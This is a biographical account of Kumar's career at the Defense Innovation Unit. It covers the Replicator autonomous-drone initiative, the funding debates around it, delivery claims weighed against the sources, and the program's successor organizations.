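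As an example of the problem, Walter said he had heard that Indo-Pacific Command received several types of small drone through Replicator but could not afford to test them properly against each other. He wanted Congress to add to the $220 million a year that DIU Fielding set aside to support the combatant commands. The example is secondhand, and Walter works for an investment firm, Marlinspike Partners, but this kind of testing needs little money, and a commander cannot easily wait two years for it.

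Kumar also stressed how much DIU relied on the trust of Congress, and that reliance makes her proposal harder to carry out. Legislators control what the Pentagon buys largely by tying money to specific purposes. Even when they loosened that control for DIU, a small office, they told the Pentagon's leaders to report on how they were funding and coordinating the work. Before doing the same for many more offices, legislators would want evidence that the flexible money had produced better results, which DIU had trouble providing because it lacked performance goals.

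Flexible funding has gained support since then, though nothing ties this to Kumar in particular. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a common recommendation among defense experts. A January 2026 memorandum requires the officials who manage groups of weapons programs to include money for adding new technology quickly, starting with the 2028 budget.

### Principal deputy director and departure

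Kumar's last title at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was principal deputy director, the second-in-command. DIU still used the title this way in 2026, when it listed Matthew Shortal as principal deputy under its director, Owen West.

The date of her promotion is uncertain. On December 12, 2024, both the Hudson Institute's *Accelerating Replicator and Fielding Technologies for Today's Fight* (2024) and the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Official Discusses Progress on Replicator* called her "deputy director". If that was her exact title, she was principal deputy for less than six weeks before the Biden administration ended on January 20, 2025. Both may instead have shortened her title, since neither included the "strategy, policy and national security partnerships" part of her original one, in which case she may have been promoted earlier in 2024.

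The Belfer Center also calls Kumar DIU's "highest-ranking political official", which she could be while working for Beck, the director, because he does not seem to have been a political appointee. Political appointees normally leave with the administration that appointed them, but the Pentagon had advertised the director's job publicly in 2022, Brown had held it under both Trump and Biden, and Beck stayed on for seven months after Trump returned to office.

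She most likely left with the administration in January 2025. She had left by the 2025–2026 academic year, when Perry World House introduced her as DIU's former principal deputy director. Beck resigned in August 2025, and the Pentagon put Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of DIU, with Michael Dodd as acting deputy director, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *CTO to Lead Defense Innovation Unit* (2025).

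## Replicator and her work after leaving government

Kumar's main project at DIU was Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced on August 28, 2023. China had more ships, missiles and troops, and Hicks wanted to counter that advantage with large numbers of "attritable" autonomous systems, which are uncrewed and cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose them. Her target was "multiple thousands" of these systems in 18 to 24 months, or between February and August 2025.

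The idea for Replicator predated Kumar's job at DIU. In their history *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, write that Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior advisor for innovation, proposed in June 2023 that the Pentagon's leaders choose one kind of technology and deliver it fast. Their small group called the plan "The Thing" until Sherman picked the name Replicator, which reminded him of the replicators in *Star Trek*. The name also expressed a second aim, to repeat the process with other kinds of equipment.

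In the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), the panel's moderator introduced Kumar as one of the "key authors" of the Replicator concept. That seems generous, because Hicks and Sherman name about a dozen people who helped develop it and she is not among them. She was still at A&S at the time, where she may have been one of the advisors Hicks's team consulted before the announcement. Kumar called Hicks "the driving force".

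### The "engine room"

The armed services proposed most of the systems and bought them under their own contracts. Senate appropriators wanted the services to stay in charge of buying, and Hicks thought the services would change their habits only if they did the work themselves. DIU's job was to find out what was holding up each system and bring together the officials who could fix it. Hicks called this role the "engine room". Beck chaired monthly meetings on the project, while Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired quarterly ones.

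The group learned at its first quarterly meeting, on September 28, 2023, that Kumar was moving to DIU. Hicks and Sherman describe her as a "trusted and talented convener, liaison, and ambassador" who settled problems between Pentagon offices, represented DIU at several dozen congressional briefings, and spoke to think tanks and the press. They refer to her from the start by her later title, principal deputy director. Hicks led the project and had reason to praise the people who ran it, but this account of Kumar's duties is much more specific than those in her official biographies.

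Replicator was meant to save time by doing several steps at once. Normally a combatant command states a need, the Joint Staff confirms it and an armed service confirms it again, with a memo passing from one office to the next. For Replicator, the officials could settle the matter together on a secure call. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), they worked out with Indo-Pacific Command which missions mattered most, surveyed what the services were already developing, and decided which of those systems to speed up first. DIU then asked companies for new products to fill the gaps.

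The Defense Department planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a request to move $300 million from other programs, $200 million in the 2024 budget and a $500 million request for 2025. Kumar said the first money came from programs that were not going to spend all their funds that year. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so the department operated on an extension of the old budget for that whole year.

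### Kumar's forecasts

In January 2024 Kumar said the project was on track. Hicks had chosen the first group of systems just before Christmas, and the team was looking for anything that could keep them from being "in the hands of the warfighter" by the deadline, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Official Says Replicator Initiative Remains On Track*. GovCon Wire reported that she said at the Potomac Officers Club's conference that month that the team had done in five months what normally takes two to three years. She saw no need to ask Congress for new legal powers because the department could combine the contracting methods and authorities it already had.

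The team had moved quickly, but her comparison was probably too favorable. So far it had mostly defined the need and chosen the systems, which Hicks and Sherman say can take one to two years in the normal process. The systems still had to be manufactured, and none had reached the troops. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timeline, except in very limited cases outside the normal rules.

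The first deliveries came in the spring of 2024. The Pentagon at first named only the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Kumar later recalled that the manufacturer had been producing them "in the single digits" when the Pentagon chose to scale up production through Replicator.

Hicks announced a second group that November. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), it included two small reconnaissance drones for the Army, a loitering munition for the Marines, an Air Force test vehicle and some classified systems. The department had considered more than 500 companies across both groups and given contracts to more than 30, three quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry.

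At the Hudson Institute on December 12, 2024, Kumar said Replicator was "in good shape" sixteen months in and vendors were "sprinting" to get systems off their production lines, according to the Department of Defense. Trump had already won the election, and a new administration would be in charge for most of the eight months left in Replicator's schedule. Kumar stayed only into the "early weeks" of 2025, according to a Brookings Institution moderator.

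### Replicator 2 and her three lessons

By December 2024 DIU was also working on Replicator 2, which was meant to protect important bases and troop concentrations from small drones. Austin had chosen this focus in September from options Hicks brought him. He had commanded troops in Iraq, where cheap roadside bombs killed and wounded many Americans, and he saw a similar threat in cheap drones. Hicks again set a deadline of 18 to 24 months.

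Kumar named three lessons from the first phase that DIU was applying to the second:

- **Tell industry clearly what the Pentagon wants.** She called this a "demand signal". A week after Austin signed a classified counter-drone strategy, DIU had already met with companies and investors to explain what it would buy.
- **Start early on the hardest problems.** In many cases, she said, these were software problems.
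- **Talk to Congress early and often.** DIU had already told lawmakers what kinds of equipment it wanted to field and where.

Each lesson matches a weakness in the first phase. In December 2023, people in the industry complained to Politico that the Pentagon's approach was "disorganized and confusing". The Congressional Research Service noted that some members of Congress had also struggled to get information. Secrecy was part of the cause, because Hicks did not want China to learn which systems the military was buying.

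### Software, autonomy and human control

Asked in December 2024 what DIU had learned from Ukraine, Kumar said drone software there needed upgrades every three to four weeks. She said upgrading that often would take a very different kind and amount of investment from the Pentagon, which had not historically funded software well or updated it quickly. She also thought frequent updates would ease what she called "paralysis" in the armed services, which hesitate to buy a system if they expect new technology or threats to overtake it soon. These remarks come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*.

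She saw two other big software challenges. One was "collaborative autonomy", in which uncrewed systems coordinate with each other, and the other was command and control, the software commanders use to direct and monitor the systems. At Brookings in August 2025, she said these mattered because thousands of machines were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to orchestrate them all. She said that the technology becomes much more complex once a group grows beyond about 30 systems, and that the military had not yet mastered groups of either identical or mixed types.

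Kumar admitted that she came to this view late. When Hicks announced the target, she first thought about how to get more hardware, and she said of the software, "I wish I had thought about it earlier". She credited Beck with more foresight. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase at DIU, said his team spent about six months just bringing together test and operational data from across the department so that developers could use it. Kumar added that nobody had settled who would own and maintain software shared by several services.

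The Brookings moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, also asked the panel whether swarms of drones should ever go on the offensive on their own. Kumar answered other parts of his question, but in her closing remarks she said the main constraints on such systems were organizational and human. The military still had to test them quickly, work through its policy directive on autonomous weapons and decide "where is there appropriate human judgment". She guessed that this would take longer than the technology. She did not say where she thought human judgment was appropriate.

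Allen was more definite. He expected machines to take over narrow tasks, such as hitting a tank's track instead of its armor, while commanders would still have to use judgment in deciding to attack. He thought that judgment would matter more than before, because war often presents situations unlike those in AI's training data, and AI performs poorly in them. Others were less sure that policy would keep up. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) linked Replicator to those decisions three months after the launch, and the Congressional Research Service still listed the program's consistency with the department's ethical principles as an issue for Congress in 2026.

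### Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract

Allen had joined Replicator in late 2023, after a job interview in which Kumar told him it would focus on outcomes. She later praised him for insisting that the team plan what to classify and what to say in public while the systems were still in development.

Kumar and Allen appeared together at Brookings on August 21, 2025, days before the deadline. Allen said the team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left a couple of months earlier and had put thousands more on contract. He called this "sort of mission accomplished". Kumar gave no figures. Her standard in January 2024 had been systems in the hands of troops by August 2025, so drones that were only on contract did not count toward it.

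Most of the later reports of "hundreds" are weaker evidence than they look. The Congressional Research Service attributes its figure to one former official and links to the Brookings event, so it is almost certainly repeating Allen. Responsible Statecraft took the figure from the Congressional Research Service and contrasted it with officials' claims of success. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) adds a little more evidence, reporting that several current and former officials had suggested a total in the hundreds. The Pentagon would not confirm any number.

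Allen's count also ended around June, while systems were still coming off the production lines. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether industry delivered enough by the end of August, and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. But the program very probably missed its deadline. It would have needed to go from hundreds of systems to thousands in about two months, and if it had, the Pentagon would have had good reason to announce it, even if it kept the details secret.

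### Competing explanations

Kumar said at Brookings that Replicator had taken deliberate risks, funding some systems already in production and some new ones that might not work. New companies might not produce hundreds or thousands of units in two years, but she thought the extra manufacturing capacity would be useful later. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people from the Pentagon and industry, and its sources made a similar point as a criticism, saying that DIU had favored newcomers whose products were still prototypes.

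Other sources in the same article blamed the normal acquisition process, much as Greenwalt had predicted. One former official blamed the Trump administration for treating Replicator as "an extremely low priority", and another said DIU had to buy drones itself when the services bought fewer. Nobody has published the delivery figures that would show how much each factor mattered.

The program also had technical problems. The Wall Street Journal reported a string of test failures in September 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. Kumar had said a few weeks earlier that the testers were "blowing up some boats" and that this was what testing looked like. That is a fair defense of experimental software, but it is less reassuring about a program that was supposed to have finished fielding its systems that month.

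Kumar and the program's critics also disagreed about the shared leadership. She thought it had been right to leave purchasing to the services, testing to the research office and battle plans to the combatant commands, because the other offices would not have learned to work faster if DIU had done more by itself. She acknowledged "some tension". An industry source told The Washington Times that Replicator was "caught in between multiple departments" and that some of the services disliked DIU, though others disputed that. Both accounts could be right, since giving many offices a stake in a project can also slow it down.

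Allen offered some evidence for Kumar's side. He said the Navy had used DIU's contracting methods to start building what would probably be the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. He also described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later, the commander counted Replicator's systems among his most lethal weapons, but his staff spent about an hour listing things to fix. Allen thought land forces in particular needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

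Kumar, too, thought spending on autonomous systems should be many times the half billion dollars a year that Replicator received, though she said the Pentagon's "perennial innovation problem" came much more from its culture than from its budget or legal powers. She also praised Congress for giving DIU flexible money. She seems to have thought that culture was the obstacle to starting, but that growth would take much more money. She pointed out that American drones of a certain type cost $150,000 to $200,000, while rivals could make theirs for tens of thousands. Replicator's orders were also too small to test whether suppliers of batteries and other parts could support production in the hundreds of thousands.

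### What became of the program

The Pentagon split Replicator between two groups. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved the counter-drone phase to a new task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. The first phase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. Some insiders told The Washington Times they feared the move to DAWG would make the program less accessible to the rest of the military, while others said DIU had always meant to hand it over.

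Whether Replicator survived depends on what counts as survival. According to a commentary in Defense One (2026), the Pentagon "officially dissolved" it in late 2025, while Hicks and Sherman argue that its core endures. The head of Indo-Pacific Command, its main customer, said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive".

The administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, Replicator's successor, for 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The increase overstates DAWG's growth, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all of the department's spending on unmanned systems, including training and upkeep. Most of the money depends on a special budget bill outside the regular defense budget, Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April. In September, DAWG's director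 still did not know whether it would come, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

Later that month, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should start work in late 2027, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. West took leave from DIU to run a new office that buys unmanned systems and to help set up the command.

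### Posts since leaving DIU

Kumar has held four posts since leaving government, all of which are or appear to be part-time or advisory. She was a distinguished visiting fellow at Perry World House in the 2025–2026 academic year, the only one of the four posts with dates given. She is also a non-resident research fellow at CSET and a senior advisor at The Asia Group. The Belfer Center lists her as a senior fellow, a position Hicks now also holds there.

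Her biographies at Perry World House, CSET and The Asia Group each leave out her posts at the other two, so it is unclear which she took first. None of them lists any publications. The Brookings discussion is her most detailed public account of Replicator.
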